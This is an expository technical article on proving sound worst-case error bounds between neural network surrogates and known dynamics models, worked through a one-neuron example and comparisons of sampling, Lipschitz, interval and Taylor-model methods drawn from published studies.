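# Sound error bounds for neural surrogates of a known dynamics model

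## The reference model, the neural surrogate and the error between them

A dynamics model is a mathematical description of how a system changes over time, such as the equations of a swinging pendulum or a simulator of a power grid. When a model is slow to run or hard to analyze, engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate it and work with the network instead. The network, called a surrogate, gives answers that are close to the model's but rarely exact. A sound error bound is a proven limit on the difference between the two across every state in a given region, including states nobody tested. With such a bound, an engineer can do the calculations on the network and still reach conclusions that hold for the original model.

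The original model is called the reference model and written f, and the surrogate is written N. The subject and its vocabulary come from both control engineering and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines.

### States, models and reachable sets

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular speed. A reference model can take either of two forms. A vector field gives the rate of change of the state x, dx/dt = f(x), while a step map gives the state one time step later, f(x). Much of the theory applies to both, since f maps a state to a list of numbers in either case, but an error in f has a different meaning in each. If a surrogate for a step map is off by 0.1, the predicted state is off by 0.1 after one step. The same error in a surrogate for a vector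 field makes the prediction start to drift at 0.1 per unit of time, and the resulting error in the state depends on how long the drift lasts and whether the dynamics amplify or damp it.

The domain X is the bounded set of states, and of inputs if the system has any, over which the error bound is claimed to hold. For a water tank, it might be every level between empty and full.

From one starting state, the model produces one path, called a trajectory. Safety questions usually concern many starting states, because nobody knows the initial state exactly. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines the reachable set at time t as the set of all states the system can be in at that time, starting from any state in a given initial set and under any admissible input. For many types of system, no algorithm can decide whether a given state belongs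 to the reachable set. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, no trajectory can be in an unsafe state at that time. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe states it contains may lie outside the reachable set.

Simulation gives no such assurance. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan construct a small example of a system that switches between four modes. One mode appeared in only 6 of 5,000 random trajectories. A tester who stopped after a few hundred runs could easily have concluded that the mode was unreachable.

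In this field, a sound method never returns a false bound and never excludes a state that the system can reach. The difficulty is getting sound bounds that are also small enough to be useful. A verifier that always returned "the error is at most a billion" would be sound for most systems of practical interest, but useless.

### Why anyone replaces a known model

If f is already known, a network that copies it imperfectly looks like a step backwards. There are two common reasons for taking it.

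One reason to use a surrogate is that some verifiers handle the network more easily than the original model. Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, each neuron is therefore either on or off. Each on-off pattern holds on a flat-sided region of the state space, and within that region the network computes an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Affine dynamics are far easier to analyse than curved ones. Chen and Sankaranarayanan reported that set propagation, which pushes a whole set of states forward in time, could handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables and switching linear systems with hundreds, but only tens of variables once the dynamics were nonlinear.

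In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) trained small ReLU networks to imitate nonlinear vector fields, proved an error bound for each, and translated the result into a hybrid automaton, a machine with finitely many modes and simple continuous dynamics in each mode. They then checked safety with SpaceEx, a tool that specialises in affine dynamics. Two of their test models are not locally Lipschitz, which means roughly that the vector field becomes infinitely steep somewhere. The network method verified both, in 19 and 59 seconds. Flow\*, a mature tool that works on the nonlinear equations directly, could handle neither because it relies on derivatives. The network method also verified a water tank model in 49 seconds, for which Flow\* gave no result, and a model called Exponential in 308 seconds, on which the error in Flow\* blew up before the end of the time horizon.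 Flow\* was faster on the two models that both methods verified, taking 1.3 seconds against 215 for a jet engine and 62 against 219 for a steam governor, so the case for using a network rests on models that direct tools cannot verify.

The other reason is speed. Mulle, Kang and Gong (2025), in *HiPreNets*, took a known equation with 20 state variables for a ten-generator power system and trained a network to predict the state five seconds ahead in one evaluation. They generated their data with a Forward Euler solver, which needs 5,000 steps of a thousandth of a second each to cover the same interval. The network ran 238 times faster than the Forward Euler simulation. Its worst error is an estimate, taken as the largest error over a finite set of samples, and no proof covers the states in between. Miguel, Leao and Feng (2026), in *Can Time Series Foundation Models Serve as Surrogates*, reported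 that their surrogate ran 563 times faster than the physics-based simulation of a smaller grid.

Figures like these describe a surrogate that replaces the whole simulation. A surrogate that replaces only one component can fail to speed up the simulation at all. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) took an astrophysics code and replaced the physics routine that was slowest per call with a neural network. The network was 5.8 times faster per call, but the complete simulation ran at about the same speed as before. The routine accounted for only 16.9% of the running time on the processor that limited the overall speed, so even a network that took no time to run could have sped up the simulation by a factor of at most about 1.2.

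### The network, the model and the machine

The surrogate N is a neural network that imitates the reference f, which is meant to describe the physical plant g. Loose use of terms like "the model" or "the true dynamics" can confuse these three systems.

The power system of Mulle and colleagues shows all three. The real electricity grid in New England is g. A reduced-order model of that grid, made up of 20 coupled equations, is f. The network trained to reproduce the solutions of those equations is N. The equations leave out a good deal, as any usable model must, and a network that matched them perfectly would reproduce every simplification in them.

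The error bounds treated here limit the difference between the surrogate N and the reference model f. The difference between f and the real system g is model mismatch, a separate problem with its own methods. Althoff and colleagues list checking that a model captures the real system's behaviour as a distinct task, called conformance checking.

Comparing N with f is tractable because f can be inspected everywhere. If f is a formula, a verifier can do more than run it on many inputs. It can analyze the formula itself, work out how steeply it can bend between two points, and so draw conclusions about infinitely many states at once. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) relies on this access to search for the worst error over the full range of inputs. Its networks imitate the equations that relate voltages to power flows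 in a grid. These equations are static, but the network is compared with a known formula in the same way. When a network is trained on measurements of an unknown plant, there is no known f to compare it with, so its guarantees have to rest on data. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), for example, the computed sets contain a new trajectory only with a chosen probability, and only if it comes from the same distribution as the data.

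The word "certified" can mislead here, because some papers also use it for results that don't compare N with anything. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes certified reachable sets for robots, in some cases using networks that learned the dynamics because no analytical model was available. Those sets contain every state the learned network can reach from the stated initial states, but the certificate doesn't establish whether the network resembles any other system.

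The label "reference" means that the surrogate is compared against f, not that f is true. In one experiment in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) used a large neural network as the reference and certified a much smaller one against it.

### What a certified bound states

The error function e(x) = N(x) − f(x) takes a state and returns one number for each output of the model. Most of this work measures the size of the error with the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value among these numbers. An error of (0.03, −0.05), for example, has size 0.05. A bound in this norm limits every output separately, so the reference value must lie in a box around the network's prediction. This norm also lets the verifier check the outputs one at a time.

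A number ε is a certified error bound for N on X if there is a proof that

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X,

where the bars stand for the maximum norm. Mathiesen and colleagues state the definition for vector fields and step maps alike. They call a network that satisfies it a neural abstraction, following Abate and colleagues, and they read the pair of N and ε as a new system: the network plus an unknown disturbance that may take any value up to ε at any moment. Every trajectory of f that stays inside X is also a trajectory of this disturbed system, which is why a safety proof for the disturbed network carries over to f. It does not carry over in the other direction. If the disturbed network can reach an unsafe state, f may still be safe.

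Some reference models include a disturbance to represent, for example, wind or sensor noise. Abate and colleagues allow for a disturbance of size up to δ by requiring the network to stay within ε − δ of f, so that ε covers both the disturbance and the network's error.

The definition applies only to states in X, and it does not require ε to be the smallest valid bound. If 0.05 is a valid bound, so is 0.5. A true bound may also be hard to prove, and most of the technical effort in the field goes into finding proofs.

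### A surrogate with one neuron

The smallest useful example has one state variable and one neuron. Let the domain be the interval from 0 to 1 and let the reference be the step map

f(x) = x²,

so that a system at 0.5 moves to 0.25, then to 0.0625, and so on towards zero. A system that starts in the domain stays in it. The surrogate is

N(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5).

The neuron is off below x = 0.5 and on above it, so N has two affine pieces, 0.5x on the left half of the domain and 1.5x − 0.5 on the right. (The term 0.5x is a direct connection from input to output, which many definitions of a network permit.) The exact error takes only a few lines of algebra to derive, so the example can be used to check any method that claims to bound it, even though squaring a number doesn't require a surrogate in practice.

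On the left half the error is

e(x) = 0.5x − x² = 0.0625 − (x − 0.25)².

The square on the right is never negative, so the error is never more than 0.0625, and it reaches that value when x = 0.25. It falls to zero at both ends of the piece, x = 0 and x = 0.5. On the right half

e(x) = 1.5x − 0.5 − x² = 0.0625 − (x − 0.75)²,

which has the same shape with its peak at x = 0.75 and zeros at x = 0.5 and x = 1.

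| x | f(x) | N(x) | e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

N − f therefore lies between 0 and 0.0625 over the whole domain, so the smallest valid ε is 0.0625. This agrees with a general result that Yarotsky (2016) used in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* to show how efficiently deep networks can square a number. If straight segments join points on the curve x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced positions from 0 to 1, the largest error is 2^(−2m−2). The surrogate N joins three such points, so m = 1 and the largest error is 2^(−4), or 0.0625. Doubling the number of segments divides the largest error by four.

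A verifier that returned ε = 0.1 for this pair would be sound but somewhat loose. A result of 0.06 would be wrong by a small margin, because the error exceeds 0.06 when x is between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8, a fifth of the domain. The bound also depends heavily on where the domain ends. At x = 1.5 the reference gives 2.25 and the surrogate 1.75, so the error is eight times the certified bound and has the opposite sign.

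Inside the domain the error is never negative, because x² curves upwards and a straight segment between two points on the curve lies above it. ε alone does not show this, since it allows errors of either sign. Lowering the whole surrogate by 0.03125 would centre the error around zero and halve the smallest valid ε, but the surrogate would no longer be exact at 0, 0.5 and 1.

Even a gap this small can cause a predicted reachable set to omit states that the reference can reach. Suppose the system starts somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. After one step the reference can be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36, while the surrogate predicts the range from 0.2 to 0.4. The prediction omits the states between 0.16 and 0.2, and if one of them were unsafe, an analysis of N alone would miss it. Widening the predicted range by 0.0625 at each end gives 0.1375 to 0.4625, which contains every state that the reference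 can reach.

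## Why tested error is not a bound over the whole domain

The largest difference between the surrogate and the reference over a set of tested inputs is a lower bound on the surrogate's worst error, because an untested input may give a larger difference. Inflation, which enlarges the surrogate's predictions until they contain every output the reference can produce, requires an upper bound.

In the one-neuron example, a tester might evaluate the error at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The largest error at these points is 0.06, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The true maximum is 0.0625, which occurs between grid points, at 0.25 and 0.75. Using 0.06 as the bound therefore breaks the guarantee. From x = 0.25 the surrogate predicts 0.125, so a bound of 0.06 gives a range from 0.065 to 0.185, but the reference moves to 0.0625, just below that range.

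Other choices of test points do much worse. The surrogate agrees exactly with the reference at 0, 0.5 and 1, so testing only those three points would give an error of zero. Training tends to produce this situation because it reduces the error at the training points without controlling it at the states between them.

### How far test results fall short in practice

Developers often judge a surrogate by its mean squared error over a set of samples, but this average can hide a large error in a small region. If the error were 1 on 0.2% of the domain and zero everywhere else, the mean squared error would be only 0.002.

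Mathiesen and colleagues also measured a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, for a network that predicts whole trajectories. Given an initial state of two numbers, the network outputs the next 50 states. It uses a Koopman approach, which maps the state into a higher-dimensional space, multiplies it by a fixed matrix to advance each step, and maps each result back. They used a verifier to check whether every predicted value stayed within 0.1 of the reference for all initial states in a square. The validation error corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half that tolerance. The verifier certified 99.03% of the square in 163 seconds and found 29 violations in the remainder. All 29 came from two initial states near a corner, where the prediction exceeded the tolerance at several points along the trajectory. Mathiesen and colleagues note that training data often underrepresents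 corners.

The one-neuron surrogate has almost the same mean squared error, 0.0021, but its error never exceeds 0.0625. Only this network meets a tolerance of 0.1 everywhere, which can't be determined from the two mean squared errors.

Random testing could easily have missed the Koopman violations. They all lie in the uncertified 0.97% of the square, and 100 initial states drawn at random would miss that region about 38% of the time. The chance of missing the violations is probably higher, because the verifier sets aside a whole rectangle once it finds one violation inside it, and most of that rectangle may contain no violations. Statistical methods can use held-out data to estimate how often large errors occur, but not to bound the error at every state.

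The maximum error over a large dataset is a better guide to the worst case than the average, but it can still be far too low. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on a standard planning problem for power grids, finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet the demand at each location without overloading a line. For grids with 9 to 300 nodes, they recorded the worst violation of generator and line limits over 100,000 samples. They then computed the worst violation over the full range of demands with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation method that can search a whole domain. Their abstract reports a gap of up to one order of magnitude. On average, the computed worst case was 6.7 times the sampled one, but some ratios were much larger. In the 118-node grid, the largest line overload in the samples was 15.6 megawatts, while the computed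 worst case was 510.8 megawatts, almost 33 times as much. In the smallest grid, which has only three loads, the samples came within about 10% of the worst case.

The worst inputs lay on the boundary of the domain, as they did in the Koopman test. Venzke and colleagues found a practical remedy in training on a wider range of inputs than the network will receive in use. In three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of every load's range reduced the worst cases to less than a fifth of their original size.

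Their own figures are not quite guarantees, though. To save computing time, they took the neurons that were always on or always off across the dataset, more than half of the total, and fixed them in that state for the optimisation. The optimisation therefore covers only inputs that leave those neurons in their fixed states, and no finite dataset can establish that other inputs don't exist. The violations they found are real, but larger ones may exist, so the gap between testing and the true worst case could be wider than they reported.

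### Turning samples into a bound

To say anything about the states between samples, a verifier needs a limit on how fast the error can change. A Lipschitz constant of the error function is a number L such that

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all x and y in X.

With one state variable, L is a limit on the slope. The other ingredient is the covering radius r, the greatest distance from any state in the domain to the nearest sample. Take any state x and let s be the sample nearest to it. Then

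|e(x)| ≤ |e(s)| + |e(x) − e(s)| ≤ |e(s)| + L r.

The error at s is at most the largest sampled error, so

worst error ≤ largest sampled error + L r.

If L is a proven constant, the right-hand side is a certified error bound.

In the one-neuron example, the slope of the error is 0.5 − 2x on the left half and 1.5 − 2x on the right half. Both stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so L = 0.5. A grid of spacing 0.1 has a covering radius of 0.05 and a largest tested error of 0.06, so the bound is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.085, about a third above the true maximum. The misleading three-point grid also gives a valid bound, 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

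Getting L = 0.5 requires analysing N − f as a single function. It is often easier to find a constant for each function and add them, since a difference can't change faster than the two rates combined. On this domain, the slope of f is at most 2 and the slope of N is at most 1.5, so the sum is 3.5 and the error bound is 0.06 + 3.5 × 0.05 = 0.235, nearly four times the true maximum. The bound is loose because adding the constants allows for f rising at its steepest while N falls at its steepest. A good surrogate rises and falls with its reference, so most of the slope cancels in the difference.

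| Samples | Largest sampled error | Bound with L = 0.5 | Bound with L = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.085 | 0.235 |
| 101 | 0.0625 | 0.065 | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 0.0625 | 0.06275 | 0.06425 |

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the surrogate and the reference model. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses the sum of their two separate constants. It gives each sample its own radius, adds the allowance for that radius to the error measured at the sample, and takes the largest total as the bound. Samples can therefore be sparser where the measured error is small than where it is large. The paper also adds a term for measurement noise, which is zero if the reference is a program that can be run exactly.

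### The number of samples in higher dimensions

A covering radius of 0.05 on the interval from 0 to 1 takes ten samples, one in the middle of each tenth. In d dimensions, with distance measured in the maximum norm, it takes 10^d samples, which is 100 for two state variables and 10,000 for four. The power system model that Mulle and colleagues imitated has 20 variables, so it would take 10^20 samples. A computer that made a million comparisons per second would need about three million years to check them all.

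The constant matters more as the dimension grows. If it is 3.5 instead of 0.5, the grid must be seven times finer in every direction to keep the same allowance between samples, which multiplies the number of samples by 7 in one dimension and by 2,401 in four.

An adaptive search can do better than a uniform grid. It divides the domain into cells, evaluates the error at the centre of each, and adds L times half the cell's width to get an upper bound for that cell. It then splits the cell with the highest upper bound. On the one-neuron example, with L = 0.5, the second evaluation falls at x = 0.25 and hits the true maximum of 0.0625, but the upper bound over the whole domain is still 0.1875 after three evaluations. It falls to 0.109 after seven and 0.090 after fifteen. By then four of the eight cells have upper bounds below 0.0625, so the search can drop them.

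The lag between finding the maximum and certifying it is unavoidable for any method that knows only L and the values at chosen points. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out how many evaluations such a method needs. Write M for the largest value of |e(x)| and τ for the accuracy wanted. The number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

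∫ dx / (M − |e(x)| + τ)^d,

where the integral runs over the domain. Regions where the error is close to its maximum dominate the cost, because the search has to examine them finely. A constant function is the extreme case. The first evaluation finds its maximum, but certifying that value takes about (L/τ)^d evaluations, since a narrow bump could hide in any gap.

Training a surrogate so that its error is similar in every region makes the error function flat, and a flat function takes many samples to certify unless training also lowers L. However, the result of Bachoc and colleagues covers only methods that treat the function as a black box, and a verifier that has a formula for f can do more than sample it.

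### Constants that are only estimated

The covering argument requires a value of L that has been proved to hold over the whole domain. The steepest slope between pairs of samples is not a substitute, because it is only a lower bound on L, just as the largest sampled error is only a lower bound on the worst error. On the three-point grid, the error is zero at every point, so the estimated slope and the resulting "bound" are also zero. With eleven points, the steepest slope between samples is 0.4, which gives 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This is above the true maximum, but the calculation does not guarantee that.

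Knuth and colleagues had to estimate L because they assume no known model of the robots whose dynamics their networks learn. They repeatedly sample pairs of points, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution for extreme values to the results. Their estimate of L is the upper end of a confidence interval. They acknowledge that it exceeds the true constant only with a chosen probability, and that even this holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch.

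When the reference model is known, one can often prove a Lipschitz constant. For a formula, one can bound the derivative over the domain. For a network, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices and the maximum slopes of the activation functions gives a valid constant, though usually a loose one. Some references have no finite constant, such as the two non-Lipschitz models that Abate and colleagues tested, and the covering argument gives no bound for them.

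An otherwise rigorous certificate can also depend on an estimate. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train networks to imitate predictive controllers. Such a controller solves an optimisation problem at every time step to plan several steps ahead, then applies only the first move. The reference here is the controller, a known program that turns a state into a control input. If the network's output stays within ε of the controller's, the designers can treat the error as a disturbance and build the original controller to withstand it.

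They use the covering argument in reverse, fixing the bound they want and calculating how densely they must sample:

r = (ε − largest allowed training error) / (L of the controller + L of the network).

In the main example, a chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state, ε is 0.05, a tenth of the input range. The allowed training error is 0.01, and the constants are 3.1531 for the controller and 3.5 for the network. These values give a radius of 0.006, and covering the relevant states at that distance took 6,417,883 samples. Each sample requires solving the controller's optimisation problem, which takes a reported average of 21 milliseconds, so the full set takes about 37 hours on a single processor thread. The finished network runs 35 times faster than the controller.

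The guaranteed error bound of 0.05 is very loose. After training, the largest error on the samples was 0.0014, so nearly all of the bound allows for possible larger errors between samples. In 16,000 evaluations along simulated trajectories, the largest error was 0.00086.

The network's constant of 3.5 is proven, because Alsmeier and colleagues compute the product of the layer norms after every training step and shrink the weights if it exceeds the limit. The controller's constant is an estimate from finite differences at 10,000 points, or ten along each axis in four dimensions. If the true constant were 10, the same samples would support a bound of about 0.09 instead of 0.05. A predictive controller can also behave differently in different regions of the state space, so the theorem requires each state to have a nearby sample from its own region. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense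 coverage alone does not ensure this. The theorem holds under its stated conditions, but the example does not establish them, so 0.05 is not a certified error bound in the strict sense.

### Searching for the worst point

*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) presents a method that trains a network to reduce its worst error directly. The method minimises the largest error over the samples instead of the average, an approach called minimax regression. It uses a smooth approximation to the maximum, which is easier to optimise. After each round of training, a global optimiser searches the whole domain for the point where the network and the reference differ most, and the method adds that point to the training set before the next round. At the end, it keeps the network with the smallest worst error found.

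In one test, where a network imitated a predictive controller with four inputs, the search reduced the worst error far more than the change of objective did. Training on 100,000 random samples with the usual squared error gave a worst error of 0.399, and switching to the minimax objective on random samples gave 0.398. With 1,000 initial samples and 1,000 more from the search, the worst error fell to 0.065. The mean squared errors of the first and last networks differ by a factor of only about two, while their worst errors differ by a factor of six. Training with the search took 2,233 seconds of computing time, compared with 70 to 79 seconds without it.

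Bemporad also applies the method to a surrogate of the kind reachability analysis needs. The reference model numerically integrates the motion of a pendulum with friction and a stiffening spring to give its state 0.1 seconds later. The surrogate is a network with ten ReLU neurons for each of the two state variables. The domain covers angles from −π to π, angular speeds up to 5 radians per second in either direction, and torques up to 2 newton metres. The method starts from 100 samples, adds 50 through the search, and returns a disturbance box of ±0.0810 radians for the angle and ±2.6368 radians per second for the speed. Adding this box to the network's prediction is supposed to give a set that contains the reference model's state.

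Even if the box is valid, it is large. Bemporad gives the relative errors as 2.82% and 5.67%, but the interval for the speed is more than five radians per second wide, and the domain is ten wide. An analysis that added this uncertainty at every step would soon give little information about the speed.

Bemporad states that the box is a guaranteed error bound if the optimiser finds the true maximum error. For the realistic case in which the optimiser stops early, Bemporad shows that for any margin δ there is some number of iterations T after which the worst error is at most the largest error found plus δ. The proof uses the covering argument again. The optimiser, DIRECT, keeps subdividing the domain and eventually samples arbitrarily close to every point. Let K be the sum of the Lipschitz constants of f and N. Once DIRECT samples within δ/K of the worst point, the error at that sample is within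 δ of the maximum.

The proposition correctly establishes that a sufficient T exists, but it gives no way to calculate T or test whether a particular run has reached it. Bemporad's experiments stop the optimiser after at most 2,000 evaluations. Spread evenly over the pendulum's three inputs, these would come to fewer than 13 along each axis, with gaps of about half a radian in the angle. Near an angle of π, the spring is so stiff that the pendulum's acceleration changes by almost 3,000 radians per second squared for each radian of angle, so the error could vary widely inside such a gap. DIRECT concentrates its evaluations where the error looks large, which helps it find high values but leaves other areas more thinly covered. Because it works without a Lipschitz constant, a finished run gives the largest error found but no upper bound. Certifying a bound from the run would require a proven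 K and the covering radius of the evaluated points.

Bemporad's refinements have the same weakness. One uses separate limits for errors above and below the reference. Another trains a second network to predict how large the error can be at each input, then scales up the prediction until it covers the worst case. Both give tighter bounds than a single number, but their final values come from the same kind of truncated search. Bemporad acknowledges in the conclusion that the guarantees rely critically on the optimiser finding the true maximum, and that global optimisation scales poorly with dimension.

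The search is still useful before a proof because it produces networks with a smaller worst error, which makes a verifier more likely to certify a tight bound. The errors it finds also rule out bounds that are too small. For the pendulum, no symmetric bound on the angle error below about 0.081 radians can be valid. Showing that 0.081 itself is valid would require a separate proof.

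## Bounding the difference with intervals, Taylor models and linear relaxations

When the reference model is a formula, a verifier can bound the error over a box of states in one calculation. A box gives each state variable a range, such as an angle between 0 and 0.1 and a speed between 2 and 3. The simplest such calculation is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in a formula with a range. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7, and a − b lies between −4 and −1. Each operation returns a range that contains every possible result, so the final range is sound however long the formula is.

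Bounding the two functions separately can also give a very loose result. In the one-neuron example, x² lies between 0 and 1 on the domain. The surrogate N is the sum of 0.5x and the neuron's output, which each lie between 0 and 0.5, so N also lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the two ranges puts the error between −1 and 1, which gives a certified bound of 1, sixteen times the true maximum of 0.0625. A surrogate that matched the reference perfectly would get the same bound, because its range would also be 0 to 1.

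The subtraction combines N's largest value, which occurs only at x = 1, with f's smallest, which occurs only at x = 0, even though both functions receive the same x. This loss of information is called the dependency problem. *A library of Taylor models for PVS automatic proof checker* gives the example of x − x, which interval arithmetic puts between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1.

Smaller boxes reduce the problem because N and f vary less within each one, but the improvement is slow. With boxes of width w, the interval bound in this example can exceed the true maximum by 1.5w, so getting within 0.001 of it takes 1,500 boxes for a single state variable. *Rigorous Numerical Analysis with High-Order Taylor Models* (Hoefkens, 2001) identified the dependency problem and the growth of computation with dimension as the two obstacles that had limited interval methods since the 1960s.

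### Putting both functions in one graph

A difference network evaluates the surrogate and the reference on the same state and subtracts the results. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) shows how to build one when the reference is also a neural network. The first layer stacks the weights of the two networks so that both act on the same input. The later layers run side by side, with zero weights between the two networks. If one network has fewer layers, identity layers extend it to the depth of the other. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. The merged network computes the exact difference for every input, so the largest size of its output over the domain is the smallest valid ε.

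Merging the networks solves the dependency problem only if the verifier also keeps some record of how each value depends on x. A verifier that pushes plain intervals through the merged graph of the one-neuron example still gets −1 to 1, because by the last layer it has only two separate ranges to subtract. Xiang and Shao used NNV, a tool that represents sets of values as polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polyhedron can represent the fact that two values rise and fall together.

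They tested the method on 27 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, replacing each with a much smaller one and bounding the difference. They then checked a safety property on the small networks, with the unsafe region enlarged by the bound. This verified the property for 18 of the 24 original networks that satisfy it. Those 18 had error bounds of 0.0254 or less, while the other six had bounds of 0.0369 or more.

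The same research group has applied the idea more widely. *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the worst error of a trained network over an input set, using Lipschitz constants or set-based reachability, depending on what is known about the original system. Its examples include a model of a robotic arm. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (Cooke, Mo and Xiang, 2023) merges a network with a copy that stores its weights at lower precision.

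The surrogate and the reference can be merged into one neural network only if the reference is also a neural network. But most dynamics models contain squares, sines, square roots or products of variables, which many network verifiers cannot process directly.

### Replacing the reference with a tangent and a band

Mathiesen and colleagues get around this by replacing f, on each box, with a linear function and an interval that covers what the linear function leaves out. If c is the centre of the box, then

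f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + R(x).

J(c) is the Jacobian at the centre c, the matrix of each output's slope with respect to each variable. The first two terms give the tangent to f at c, which is a line in one dimension and a plane in two. The remainder R(x) is the gap between f and this tangent. It is zero at the centre and usually grows towards the edges of the box.

Taylor's theorem gives a formula for the remainder, known as the Lagrange form. For output j,

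R_j(x) = ½ (x − c)ᵀ H_j(ξ) (x − c),

where H_j is the matrix of second derivatives and ξ is some point between c and x. Nobody knows where ξ is, but that doesn't matter if M_j is a proven limit on the size of H_j over the whole box. In that case

|R_j(x)| ≤ ½ M_j |x − c|²,

with distance measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. For x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the second derivative is 2 everywhere and no point is more than 0.5 from the centre, so the remainder lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

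The remainder bound can be tightened if the function is known to be convex or concave. A convex function curves upwards and never goes below its tangent, so its remainder is never negative and is largest at one end of the interval. A concave function curves downwards and never goes above its tangent, so its remainder is never positive. Since x² is convex, its remainder lies between 0 and 0.25, which is half the width of the Lagrange interval. The rule for concave functions also works for √x near zero, where the second derivative is infinite and the Lagrange formula gives no bound. On the interval from 0 to 2c, the tangent at c overestimates √x by at most √c/2, which shrinks as the interval does.

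To find the remainder when one function is nested inside another, Mathiesen and colleagues multiply the inner function's remainder by the outer function's slope, then add the outer function's own remainder. If the outer function has a fixed range, as sine does, they also cut off any part of the band outside that range.

In the one-neuron example with a single box, the tangent at x = 0.5 is x − 0.25. Adding the remainder gives

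x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x.

The surrogate is at most 0.25 above the lower line, at x = 0 and x = 1, and at most 0.25 below the upper line, at x = 0.5. The certified bound is therefore 0.25, a quarter of the interval result. Because the lines depend on x, the calculation accounts for N and f rising together.

Splitting the domain at 0.5 gives two boxes. On the left half the tangent at 0.25 is 0.5x − 0.0625 and the remainder is at most 0.0625, so

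0.5x − 0.0625 ≤ x² ≤ 0.5x.

The surrogate equals 0.5x there, so N − f lies between 0 and 0.0625. On the right half, x² lies between 1.5x − 0.5625 and 1.5x − 0.5, and the surrogate again equals the upper line, so the same bounds hold. The error bound over the whole domain is therefore 0.0625, and no sound method can give a smaller one.

That exact match is partly luck, because the largest errors occur at the centres of the two boxes, where the tangent touches the curve. With four equal boxes, they occur at the edges, where the tangent is least accurate, and the bound rises slightly.

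| Equal boxes | Interval bound | First-order Taylor bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.0781 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.0664 |
| 64 | 0.0859 | 0.0626 |

Once there are four boxes, each doubling of their number halves the excess over 0.0625 with intervals and cuts it by three quarters with tangents. The tangent method comes within 0.001 of the true maximum with 16 boxes, compared with 1,500 for intervals.

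### Certify, refute or split

The algorithm of Mathiesen and colleagues starts from a chosen tolerance ε and tries to prove that the error never exceeds it. They suggest taking ε from the largest error seen in training or from the needs of the application. Write T_j(x) for the tangent to output j, and R_j^min and R_j^max for the ends of its remainder interval. For each box, a network verifier searches for a state x that satisfies either

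T_j(x) + R_j^max − N_j(x) ≥ ε

or

N_j(x) − T_j(x) − R_j^min ≥ ε.

At such a state, the surrogate would be at least ε below the top of the band or at least ε above the bottom. These conditions are linear apart from N, so they are suitable for a network verifier. Mathiesen and colleagues use Marabou 2.0, which extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs to neural networks.

If no such state exists, the surrogate is within ε of every value in the band, and therefore within ε of f, so the algorithm certifies the box. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm evaluates f and N there. If they differ by more than ε, the state is a true counterexample, and the algorithm reports it. Otherwise the violation came from the width of the band, so the algorithm cuts the box in half and tries again on each half.

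If a box's remainder interval is wider than ε, the algorithm splits the box immediately to avoid a computationally intensive verifier call. A surrogate can be within ε of both edges of a band up to 2ε wide, so the threshold could be as high as 2ε, but the stricter one leaves some room for the surrogate's own error.

Suppose the tolerance in the one-neuron example is 0.07. The band on the full domain is 0.25 wide, so the algorithm splits the domain without calling the verifier. The band on each half is 0.0625 wide, and the surrogate is never more than 0.0625 from either edge, so both halves pass.

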